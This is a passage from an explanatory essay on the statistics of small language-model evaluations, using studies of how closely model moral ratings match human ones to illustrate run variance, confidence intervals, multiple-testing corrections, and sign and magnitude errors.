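| 2 | 1/3 | 18% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 29% |
| 6 | 5/9 | 33% |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 42% |

This example favours extra runs, because the answers to many of its questions are close to a coin toss. In the moral example, the run variance is only a quarter of the variance between items, so two runs cut the total variance by 10% and unlimited runs cut it by 20%. Researchers cannot tell from single runs which case applies to their test, because one answer per item does not separate the two kinds of variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each item, but this gives only a rough estimate of the possible gain. In their data, the median model's variance with one run was 1.34 times its variance with unlimited runs. Pilots on half of the problems estimated this ratio for the other half with an average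 error of 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 using all five runs.

The best K also depends on prices. If a new item costs c_i, including its human ratings, and one model answer costs c_a, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the most precise design within a fixed budget is

K = √[(v_e/v_b) × (c_i/c_a)]

Suppose 40 human ratings of an item cost $4 and a model answer costs one cent. The formula then gives √(0.25 × 400) = 10 runs. A budget of $410 would pay for 102 items with one run each (standard error 0.111), 100 items with ten runs each (0.101) or 91 items with fifty runs each (0.105). These errors differ little, so the exact number of runs matters little. If the human ratings already exist, new items cost almost nothing, and the team should use every suitable item before paying for second runs.

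Some researchers prefer to add runs in batches until the interval is narrow enough. This works if they choose the width in advance, but stopping as soon as the result becomes significant would produce too many false findings. The interval also has to match the conclusion. About eight runs of each item give a 95% interval of ±0.1 points for the 12 items alone. If the conclusion is about all acts of that kind, more runs can never narrow the interval below about ±0.57, so a team aiming for ±0.5 would never reach it.

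Ranking models is a stronger reason for a second run. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times each, in two languages and with two prompts. Three runs instead of one reduced the standard error of a score by only about 5%. But in 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the three-run result. Two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

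The two findings are consistent, because ranking models on a fixed set of problems means comparing them item by item, and run noise matters most in such comparisons. However, the three-run result is itself an estimate, and each single run supplied a third of its data. A single swap between two nearly equal models also counted as a reversal. Every contrast that was significant after one run stayed significant after three. Two runs are a reasonable default for ranking models on one list of items, but they do not show that the ranking would hold on another list.

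### Using answer probabilities instead of runs

If the researcher can see the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers, a single request can replace many runs. The model in the earlier example rates an act 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%, so its expected rating is 0.25 × 2 + 0.70 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.8, the same as the average of unlimited runs. In Miller's example, using the expected rating removes the whole run variance of 1/6 but leaves the variance between items unchanged.

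The method works only if the model answers immediately. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the probabilities at the end apply only to that chain of reasoning, and another run could produce a different chain. Ratings with minus signs or decimals take several tokens, so the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens in each possible answer. For −4, this is the probability of the minus sign times the probability of "4" after it. Some companies do not reveal token probabilities, so repeated runs are the only option for their models.

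### Why a lower temperature does not help

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all run noise, but Miller advises against it unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In his example of a true-or-false test, the items' chances of a correct answer at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets an item with a 51% chance right and one with a 49% chance wrong. The run variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

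The total variance for a single run is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature does not reduce it. At a temperature of 1, averaging over runs could bring the variance down towards 1/12, but at zero every run repeats the same answers, so averaging cannot reduce it. Wang found a similar trade-off in real data from a programming test. Most of the noise came from the models' answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

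A lower temperature can also shift the score. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across items, the average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at zero, because the model then always succeeds on the three quarters of items where its chance is above one half. The variance between items also becomes about five times as large. Greedy decoding is the right choice if people will use the model that way, but its identical answers do not show that the test is more precise.

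## Confidence intervals and significance tests with few items

The usual 95% interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for the average of many values but badly for correlations and for small tests in general. For example, if r = .95 on ten items, the interval runs from .89 to 1.01, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Better methods exist, but each makes assumptions that ten to thirty moral scenarios may not meet.

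### Fisher's interval for a correlation

A correlation near 1 has little room to rise and plenty of room to fall, so chance errors are lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the ends of the scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On the z scale, the step from r = .95 to .99 is about as long as the step from 0 to .67. Chance errors in z are roughly symmetrical, and their standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. To get a 95% confidence interval, a researcher converts r to z, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

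For r = .50 with ten items, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 1/√7 = 0.38. The interval for z runs from −0.19 to 1.29, which converts back to an interval for r of −.19 to .86. The model's true agreement with people could therefore be excellent or nonexistent.

| Observed r | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | −.19 to .86 | .07 to .77 | .17 to .73 | .34 to .63 |
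| .80 | .34 to .95 | .55 to .92 | .62 to .90 | .72 to .86 |
| .95 | .80 to .99 | .88 to .98 | .90 to .98 | .93 to .97 |

Thirty items are enough to show that a model with an observed r of .95 agrees closely with people on scenarios of that kind.

Fisher's formula assumes that both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped, but moral ratings often form two clusters. In the earlier example with good acts at +3 and bad acts at −3, the correlation varies from sample to sample only about three quarters as much as the formula implies, so the interval is wider than necessary. A single wild answer, like the one GPT-4o-mini apparently gave about the coat, makes the interval too narrow, because it can lower r much further than the formula allows for.

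### Five models and 120 possible orders

Researchers sometimes calculate a correlation across models instead of items, so n may be as low as five. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models interpret excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. They checked whether an automated judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the five models as human raters did. The judge's scores for coherence had a rank correlation of .63 with human ratings of accuracy and .67 with human ratings of nuance, but neither correlation was significant (p = .25 and .22).

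With five models, a rank correlation can reach p < .05 only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exact reverses. Five models can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and if the two rankings were unrelated, each order would be equally likely. A perfect match or a perfect reversal would then occur in 2 cases out of 120, so p = .017. The next strongest correlation, ρ = .90, comes from swapping one pair of neighbours, which can happen in four ways. Counting these four orders, the perfect match and the reversals of all five gives 10 cases out of 120, or p = .083.

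Han and colleagues also report two rank correlations of .90 with p = .04. In both, the judge only swapped Llama and Qwen. The .04 matches an approximation meant for larger samples, and the exact p-value is .083. These two were also among 20 correlations that they calculated from the same five models.

With four units, even a perfect order gives only p = 2/24 = .083. With six, ρ has to reach .89.

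### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Most error bars for right-or-wrong scores, such as the share of a model's verdicts that match the human majority, rely on the *central limit theorem*. According to this theorem, the average of many independent values varies around the true value in a bell-shaped pattern, even if the single values do not. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) investigated how many values are enough. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often in smaller tests.

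Much of the shortfall comes from tests in which the model gets every question right or every question wrong. The standard error of a proportion p, √[p(1 − p)/n], is then zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true value. All scores are equally likely in these simulations, so this happens in 18% of tests with ten questions (2 of the 11 possible scores) and 2% of tests with 100. These percentages would be lower for a model whose true accuracy was far from both 0 and 100%.

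The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed one. It contains every accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising:

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

Suppose a model matches the human majority on 18 of 20 scenarios. The usual (Wald) 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%, while the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. If the model matches on all 20, the Wald interval is 100% to 100%, and the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

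Bowyer and colleagues also recommend *Bayesian* intervals. These start from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible value before the test, and update it with the results. With a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely, the intervals for the two examples are almost the same as Wilson's. The simulations slightly favour this method because its prior matches how Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies. When they drew the accuracies differently, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

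Clustered standard errors, the common remedy for related questions, also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian method that accounted for the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues do not give a number of questions above which the usual method is safe, because that number depends on the test.

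Their simulations did not cover ratings on a scale. For an average gap in points, the standard adjustment is *Student's t*, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.20 for 12 items and with 2.05 for 30. In the earlier example with 12 items, the interval widens from ±0.57 to ±0.64 points. The adjustment assumes that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues found that Student's t produced intervals more than 100 percentage points wide for comparisons of two models on very small right-or-wrong tests.

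### Resampling items and shuffling ratings

The *bootstrap* needs no formula for the standard error. It works like the cluster bootstrap described earlier, except that the researcher draws single items with replacement. Each drawn item has to keep its mean human rating and all the model's runs. The researcher recalculates the correlation after each resampling, and the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions form the interval.

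The bootstrap doesn't assume bell-shaped ratings, but it does assume that the test items resemble the ones the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, which is a strong assumption with only ten items. If none of the ten is contested, no resample will contain a contested act. A resample of ten contains only about 6.5 different items on average and leaves out any given item 35% of the time. If the model badly misjudges one act, the resampled results fall into two groups, with and without that act, and the lower end of the interval depends mostly on it. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small tests. For right-or-wrong scores, this is partly because every resample of ten right answers is also ten right answers, which gives an interval of zero width.

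A *permutation test* gives a p-value instead of an interval. In the six-item example, the shuffled model's ratings correlated with people's at .84. Its six ratings can be assigned to the six acts in 720 ways. The correlation is at least .84 in 31 of them and −.84 or lower in another 31, so p = 62/720 = .086. The standard test, which assumes normally distributed ratings, gives p = .035 for the same data.

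The permutation test assumes only that every assignment of the model's ratings to the items would be equally likely if those ratings were unrelated to people's. This assumption fails if the items come in clusters, and the researcher then has to shuffle whole clusters. With ten or more items there are millions of assignments, so software usually tries a few thousand at random.

Rejecting "no relation at all" is easy on a moral test, because a model only has to tell good acts from bad. All 31 of the high correlations come from assignments that give the three positive ratings to the three good acts. A stricter test shuffles the ratings only within the good acts and within the bad acts. This allows 36 assignments, and 31 of them match people's order at least as well as the shuffled model does, which gives a p-value of .86. The test therefore gives no sign that the model can rank acts within either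 group.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A 30-item test often contains groups of ten or fewer items that the researcher wants to analyse separately. A *hierarchical* model estimates all the groups together, using data from the other groups to inform each estimate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. The software can model runs within items, items within subjects, and subjects within broader domains, so that repeated runs are not counted as extra items.

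Suppose a test has ten lies, ten thefts and ten acts of violence. The model rates lies 1.2 points more leniently than people do, but its average bias over all 30 items is 0.3 points. Part of this 0.9-point difference is probably chance. If the average of ten items has an error variance of 0.125, and the true biases for different subjects have a variance of 0.25, the best estimate includes 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125), or two thirds, of the difference. The estimated bias for lies is then 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.9 = 0.9 points. Statisticians call this method *partial pooling*.

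Three groups contain very little information about how much subjects differ in general, so the prior, here the 0.25, largely determines how far the estimates move towards one another. Luettgau and colleagues write that the method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points, but stable estimates can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the prior implies that a model's scores in different domains differ by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right, a difference of 1.8 on that scale. With 1,257 and 6,768 answers, the data far outweighed the prior. With ten questions in each domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking which results a prior implies before fitting the model,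 and this check is essential in a small test.

Their rule for comparing two models also suits large tests better than small ones. If the two 95% intervals don't overlap, they conclude that the models differ, and if one interval lies wholly inside the other, they conclude that the models perform equally well. But two estimates with equal standard errors have to be 3.9 standard errors apart before their intervals separate, although a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. An interval from ten items is also so wide that it will often contain a narrower one even if the models differ considerably. A confidence interval for the difference between the models avoids both problems.

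### Thirty scenarios with a changed meaning

The study by Schröder and colleagues shows how much such choices can affect a real result. They used their 30 reworded scenarios to test a prediction that models would follow a scenario's wording more than its meaning. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's open model Llama-3.1 70B, and CENTAUR. Other researchers had made CENTAUR by training the same Llama model on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, and said it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. Both people and models received a warning that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not mistakes.

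The table shows each model's correlation with the mean human ratings, Fisher's 95% confidence interval for that correlation based on 30 items, and how far the model's ratings moved when the wording changed.

| Model | Original items | Reworded items | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 (.94 to .99) | .46 (.12 to .70) | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 (.98 to 1.00) | .53 (.21 to .75) | 0.42 |
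| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 (.98 to 1.00) | .64 (.36 to .81) | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | .99 (.98 to 1.00) | .61 (.32 to .80) | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. For example, they rated running on the course during a marathon to win as mildly good (1.22), but condemned taking a shortcut on the course (−2.51). GPT-4o-mini condemned both, at −3.90 and −3.80.

Agreement fell much too far to be explained by chance, since the two intervals are far apart for every model. But the reworded items are also a harder test. Every original item has a human mean rating below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a model could score very well just by separating good acts from bad. The human means for the reworded items are closer together, with a standard deviation of 1.29 instead of 2.94. If GPT-4o-mini's errors had stayed the same size, this narrower range would have lowered its correlation from .99 to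 about .95. The rest of the fall, to .53, comes from larger errors.

### How a correction separated similar models

Schröder and colleagues report that Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings still correlated significantly with human ratings on the reworded items, while those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did not. This makes it look as if two models passed and two failed.

This division comes from the correction for *multiple testing*. A researcher who runs eight independent tests at the 5% level, with no real effect in any of them, has a 34% chance of at least one false positive. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Schröder and colleagues' table contains ten sets of ratings, which form 45 pairs, and its significance levels match what multiplying each p-value by 45 would give. With 30 items, this correction raises the correlation needed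 for significance from .36 to about .57. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of .53 is just below that threshold and CENTAUR's .61 is just above it, but their confidence intervals (.21 to .75 and .32 to .80) mostly overlap.

Without the correction, GPT-4o-mini's correlation has a p-value of about .003. Only four of the 45 correlations measure how well a model agrees with people on the reworded items, and correcting for those four would leave all of them significant. Neither count is wrong, and researchers can choose one before they see the results. The correction also does not test whether one model is better than another. A direct comparison of GPT-4o-mini with Llama that accounts for their shared items and human ratings gives p = .25.

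Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all its parameters together. Partial pooling shrinks the extreme results that cause most false positives, but how much this helps depends on the prior.

### Comparing correlations from the same items

Schröder and colleagues also tested whether rewording the scenarios changed the order of people's ratings more than the models'. People's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at .54. The models' correlations were .99 for GPT-4o-mini, .89 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, .83 for CENTAUR and .80 for Llama, so the order of their ratings mostly stayed the same.

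To compare two of these correlations, Schröder and colleagues converted both to Fisher's z and divided the difference by its standard error. For Llama and people, the difference is 1.10 − 0.60 = 0.49. The published result of 1.82 matches a standard error of √(2/27) = 0.27, from the formula for two independent correlations. They used one-sided p-values, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and multiplied them by eight because they made eight comparisons. Six of the differences were significant. The exceptions were Llama, with an adjusted p-value of .28, and CENTAUR, with .12.

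But the correlations are not independent, because they come from the same 30 scenarios. If the sample happens to include many scenarios that rewording barely changes, both correlations rise together. The difference between them therefore varies less than the formula for independent correlations implies. If c is the correlation between the two z values over repeated samples, the correct standard error is

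√[2(1 − c)/(n − 3)]

The psychologist James Steiger published a test in 1980 that estimates c from the other correlations among the four sets of ratings. With the correlations that Schröder and colleagues report, c is about .39 for Llama and .34 for CENTAUR. The test result rises from 1.82 to about 2.3 for Llama, and from 2.17 to about 2.6 for CENTAUR. If the rest of their method stays the same, the p-values fall to about .08 and .03, and the difference between CENTAUR and people becomes significant. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about .16 and .07.

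Using the wrong formula therefore weakened Schröder and colleagues' case, though it would have exaggerated it if c were negative. Whether CENTAUR's result is significant still depends on whether the test is one-sided, so the sizes of the shifts are more informative. CENTAUR's ratings moved by 1.25 points and people's by 2.20. Schröder and colleagues also checked whether one regression line could predict the reworded ratings from the original ones for people and a model together. Separate lines for people and the model fitted better, both for Llama (p = .007) and for CENTAUR (p = .003).

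### Were the new scenarios too confusing?

Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that some of the reworded items made little sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in. If people can't tell what a sentence describes, their average rating may not express a moral judgement that a model ought to match.

For their own test, they reworded 72 scenarios from the 2023 study by changing how much help or harm the act causes, how vulnerable the victim is, or whether the person acts on purpose. The correlations with people's ratings were much higher than on Schröder and colleagues' items.

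| Model | 72 original items | 72 reworded items (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 (.83 to .93) |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 (.91 to .96) |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 (.92 to .97) |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 (.92 to .97) |

GPT-4o-mini scored .94 on one study's reworded items and .53 on the other's. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance in the selection of items does not explain the difference. Schröder and colleagues included rated examples in their prompts and Dillion and colleagues did not, but the kind of rewording is the more likely reason.

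Agreement fell slightly for all four models. Dillion and colleagues found no significant increase in the average error, which rose by 0.08 points (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). An increase of more than 0.20 points is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible.

They also had people rate how confusing each scenario was. The average was 2.70 for the reworded items of Schröder and colleagues, 1.58 for their own reworded items and about 1.45 for the originals in both studies. Across all 204 scenarios, models made larger errors on the more confusing ones. The analysis treats the 816 errors (four models on each scenario) as independent, which overstates the result's precision. But the relation would still be very clear if the standard error were doubled, which is the largest correction that groups of four can require.

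On Schröder and colleagues' 30 pairs, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded version than for the original.

| Adjustment | Increase in error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| For confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| For confusion and disagreement among raters | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

After both adjustments the increase is no longer significant, and Dillion and colleagues conclude that unstable human judgements probably caused much of the poor performance. Their estimates fit that conclusion, but the last interval includes both zero and 1.08, the size of the increase before any adjustment. Thirty pairs are too few to tell whether confusion and disagreement explain all of the increase or almost none of it. Dillion and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about scenarios that are clear but morally hard. Adjusting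 for disagreement may therefore remove some genuine failures.

The human averages in the original study are precise. About 187 people rated each reworded item, and their ratings had a typical standard deviation of 2.2, so the standard error of each mean is about 0.16 points. A perfect model could still have reached a correlation of about .99 with them. Any problem with these averages would lie in how people interpreted what they were rating.

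The most direct check would be to remove the confusing items and recalculate the correlations, but Dillion and colleagues do not report this. Doing it properly would require their confusion scores for individual items, though the ratings that Schröder and colleagues published for GPT-4o-mini allow a rough version.

| Reworded items included | Items | GPT-4o-mini's r |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | .52 |
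| Without the tree and the mosquito | 28 | .56 |
| Without eight odd items | 22 | .53 |
| Without only the rightfully convicted prisoners | 29 | .60 |

(The first figure differs slightly from the published .53, probably because of rounding.) The choice of the eight odd items is subjective. They include the tree, the mosquito, keeping a wife from leaving earth, painting a neighbour's dog and whipping a pony with a blade of grass. Removing them makes almost no difference. The item about a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners isn't confusing, but it matters more than the tree and the mosquito together.

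Most of GPT-4o-mini's largest errors are on sentences that are easy to understand. People gave a slightly negative rating (−0.32) to someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children, but the model gave 3.81. People saw little wrong with cutting off an elder's beard to shave him (0.48), but the model rated it −3.82. Odd scenarios therefore do not seem to be the main reason for the low correlation, at least for this model.

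The two studies also test different things. Schröder and colleagues kept the wording nearly the same while changing the meaning, to see which one a model follows. Dillion and colleagues changed both, so a model that relied heavily on wording might still do well on their items. Schröder and colleagues showed that four models, none newer than 2025, often missed changes in meaning that depended on a few words. Their 30 items do not support the broader claim that models' judgements track people's only on familiar scenarios, and Dillion and colleagues' 72 new scenarios are good evidence against it.

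Dillion and colleagues have shown that errors are larger on confusing items, and they offer a practical way to find such items in advance. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated with people's ratings at .81, compared with .46 for GPT-4o-mini and .31 for GPT-3.5. They also ran GPT-5 on the 30 disputed pairs but report its errors only combined with those of the other three models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's judgements would reflect the prisoners' guilt.

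## Wrong signs, exaggerated effects and how many items are enough

A small test can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. The risk of getting the direction wrong depends on how many standard errors the true value is from zero. For overall agreement on clear cases, this risk is very small. If a model's ratings of clearly good and clearly bad acts have a true correlation of .90 with people's, a test with 12 such items will show a negative correlation about once in 200,000 tries.

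The sign is much less certain when the true effect is small. If the true correlation among ten contested acts is .20, the observed correlation will be negative about 30% of the time. Small tests can also easily rank two good models in the wrong order. Suppose two models have true correlations of .90 and .92 with human ratings, and the errors in their z values correlate at .50. The weaker model will have the higher observed correlation in about 27% of tests with 30 items.

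Small tests can also get the direction of a wording effect wrong. Suppose a new prompt makes a model 0.1 points harsher on average, and that the variation in this effect between items and the noise in each run both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 12 items and one run per wording, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.25 points, and about one test in three will show the model becoming more lenient.

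### A negative correlation from six arguments

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) is an example of how small the groups behind a result can be. Six models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. They did this alone and after discussing the dilemma with one or two copies of themselves. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, every model gave higher ratings after discussion.

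The models also wrote arguments for their ratings. Two people read about 1% of these arguments and rated how far each one supported a utilitarian approach. Their average ratings correlated with the models' scores at .58. This mainly shows that the models' scores fitted their arguments, though Keshmirian and colleagues interpret it as fairly strong alignment with human moral intuitions. The raters were judging what each argument supported, not whether they agreed with it.

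The researchers then split the correlation by type of dilemma and by model. Fisher's formula gives the intervals in the last column.

| Group | Arguments | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six dilemma types | 134 | .58 | .46 to .68 |
| Personal (direct harm) | 42 | .53 | .27 to .72 |
| Impersonal (indirect harm) | 29 | .70 | .45 to .85 |
| Real events, killing | 24 | .60 | .26 to .81 |
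| Real events, other harm | 19 | .53 | .10 to .79 |
| Harm by action | 14 | .61 | .11 to .86 |
| Instrumental harm | 6 | −.39 | −.91 to .61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 26 | .76 | .53 to .89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | .63 | .28 to .83 |
| Gemma 3 | 20 | .50 | .08 to .77 |

The negative correlation for instrumental harm (harming some people to help more) is based on six arguments. If the true correlation were .58, a sample of six arguments would still give a negative correlation about one time in eight, and one as low as −.39 about 3% of the time. The result is weak evidence that these arguments are different, because the researchers looked at twelve groups (six dilemma types and six models), and a result this unusual in one of twelve groups is unremarkable.

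The models' correlations don't establish a ranking either. The difference between Llama 3.3's .76 and Gemma 3's .50 has a p-value of about .17. The intervals may also be too narrow, since several arguments can concern the same dilemma.

The main study has much more data, and the signs of some of its effects are clear. Across all the classic dilemmas, group discussion raised the ratings by 0.31 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.05. The analysis assumed that discussion had the same effect on every dilemma, so this standard error may be too small for conclusions about new dilemmas. However, it would have to be about three times as large to put the sign in doubt. The difference between Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 when they answered alone was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.08, so either model could be the more utilitarian.

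The sign of an effect can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. Keshmirian and colleagues report that discussion significantly increased the models' "impartial beneficence" (equal concern for everyone) overall. In their table of results by model, however, the change is negative for five of the six models and close to zero for the sixth. Subtracting the conditions in opposite orders in the two analyses would explain the contradiction. Printing the average rating in each condition would reveal such a mistake, which error bars can't do.

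### Sign errors and magnitude errors

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed two measures of how misleading a statistically significant result can be. The *Type S (sign) error rate* is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The *Type M (magnitude) error* is the average factor by which significant estimates exaggerate the true effect. Both depend on *power*, the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists.

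Let D be the true effect, s the standard error, and Φ(x) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If D is positive,

power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

The first term is the probability of a significant result with the right sign, and the second is the probability of one with the wrong sign. Dividing the second term by the power gives the sign error rate. To estimate the magnitude error, Gelman and Carlin simulate thousands of estimates, keep the significant ones, average their absolute values and divide that average by D.

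Suppose the true correlation is .10 and the test has 12 items. On Fisher's z scale, the true value is 0.10 and the standard error is 1/√(12 − 3) = 0.33, so the true value is only 0.30 standard errors from zero. The estimate will be negative about 38% of the time. It will be significant and positive 4.9% of the time, and significant and negative 1.2% of the time, so the power is about 6%. About one in five significant results will therefore have the wrong sign.

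With 12 items, only a correlation beyond about .57 in either direction is significant. Every significant result is therefore at least 5.7 times as large in magnitude as the true correlation of .10, and on average about 6.5 times as large.

With a true correlation of .30, the estimate is negative 18% of the time and the power is 15%. Only about 1% of significant estimates have the wrong sign, but significant estimates average about .67, more than twice the true value.

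| True r | Items | Estimate negative | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 12 | 38% | 6% | 20% | 6.5 times |
| .10 | 30 | 30% | 8% | 8% | 4.3 times |
| .30 | 12 | 18% | 15% | 1% | 2.2 times |
| .30 | 30 | 5% | 36% | Under 0.1% | 1.5 times |
| .60 | 12 | 2% | 55% | Under 0.1% | 1.2 times |
| .60 | 30 | Under 0.1% | 95% | Under 0.1% | 1.0 times |

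Exaggeration is a problem in many more tests than wrong signs are. Gelman and Carlin warn of exaggeration when power is below 50% and of wrong signs when it is below 10%. At 80% power, the usual target, significant estimates are only about 12% too large on average, and about one in a million has the wrong sign.

Whether a test is small depends on the size of the effect it measures. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests a true difference well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

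*Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results* (Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè, 2022) applies the method to correlations, using a well-known brain-imaging study of 13 people as an example. That study found a correlation of .88 between distress at being left out of a game and activity in one brain region. If the true correlation is .25, which later critics thought more likely, the study's power was 13%. Significant correlations would be on average 2.6 times the true value, and 3% of them would have the wrong sign. The same calculation applies to a test with 13 items.

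The assumed true effect has to come from outside the test. If researchers use the correlation they just observed, an exaggerated result will make the power look high and hide the exaggeration. Earlier studies offer some guidance on a model's overall agreement with people on varied acts. Dillion and colleagues, for example, found correlations of .89 to .97 on old and new scenarios. Much less evidence is available on how well a model ranks bad acts among themselves, so it is better to repeat the calculation for several assumed values, as in the table.

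Dividing a result by the exaggeration factor cannot correct it, because the answer depends mostly on the true correlation the researcher assumed. A significant correlation of .60 from 12 items becomes .09 if the assumed true value was .10, and .27 if it was .30.

### Noise combined with selection

In a 2017 article in *Science*, *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman argued that a significant result can overstate the true effect when the data are very noisy and researchers select results for significance. This can happen even though run noise lowers a correlation on average.

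The example with a true correlation of .30 shows why. With the reliabilities used earlier (.70 for a single model run and .90 for the human means), the expected correlation falls to .24. But with 12 items, a correlation still has to exceed .57 to be significant, and the significant ones average about .66. Correcting .66 for attenuation would raise it to .84, further from the true .30. With 300 items, nearly every test is significant, the significant correlations average about .24, and the correction brings that average back to about .30.

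Loken and Gelman's article led to a dispute about how noise affects estimates. In *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’*, Haslbeck examined their simulation code and showed that added measurement error moves estimates towards zero at every sample size. Loken and Gelman told him that their claim applied only to results selected for significance, although they had not applied that selection in their scatter plots. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) objects that they confused measurement error with sampling error, the chance variation that comes from a small sample, in the simulation. Gelman (2017) counted both as forms of noise in an interview about the article, which explains part of the disagreement.

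In the 12-item example, the exaggeration comes from having few items and keeping only significant results, which supports the critics on one point. Without noise in the ratings, the significant correlations would average .67, almost the same as the .66 with noise. Noise mainly makes significant results rarer, lowering the power from 15% to 11%. Loken and Gelman's practical warning still holds for results selected for significance.

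### Testing against a minimum effect

Daniel Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) that these two measures are less useful than many people think. Altoè, a co-author, had earlier helped to promote them. The paper's main objection to the sign error is that it adds little to the ordinary false-positive rate, because a two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result in the wrong direction at most 2.5% of the time.

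This differs from the figure of one in five because the two percentages have different denominators. In the example with a true correlation of .10 and 12 items, 1.2% of all tests give a significant result with the wrong sign. Only 6% of all tests are significant, so wrong signs make up 20% of the significant results. The 1.2% is relevant to a researcher who will publish whatever the result, and the 20% to someone reading a literature that contains only significant results.

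The critics also point out that a sceptic who has seen a result can make almost any finding look unreliable by assuming a smaller true effect. This is a fair objection to calculations made after the fact. Reporting results for a range of assumed effects lets readers see the assumptions, but the analyst still has to choose the range.

Their alternative is to test against a *minimum effect*. Researchers decide before the test on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything smaller. In a test of moral judgement, they might decide that a model can usefully stand in for survey respondents only if its true correlation with people is above .80. For the 95% interval to exclude .80, the observed correlation then has to be at least about .94 with 12 items, or about .90 with 30.

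Testing against a minimum value works better for overall agreement, because its sign is rarely in doubt. It also makes sign errors irrelevant, since a model with no true agreement would almost never pass. For a wording change, the minimum could be a shift of half a point, so that researchers don't report a tenth of a point as a discovery.

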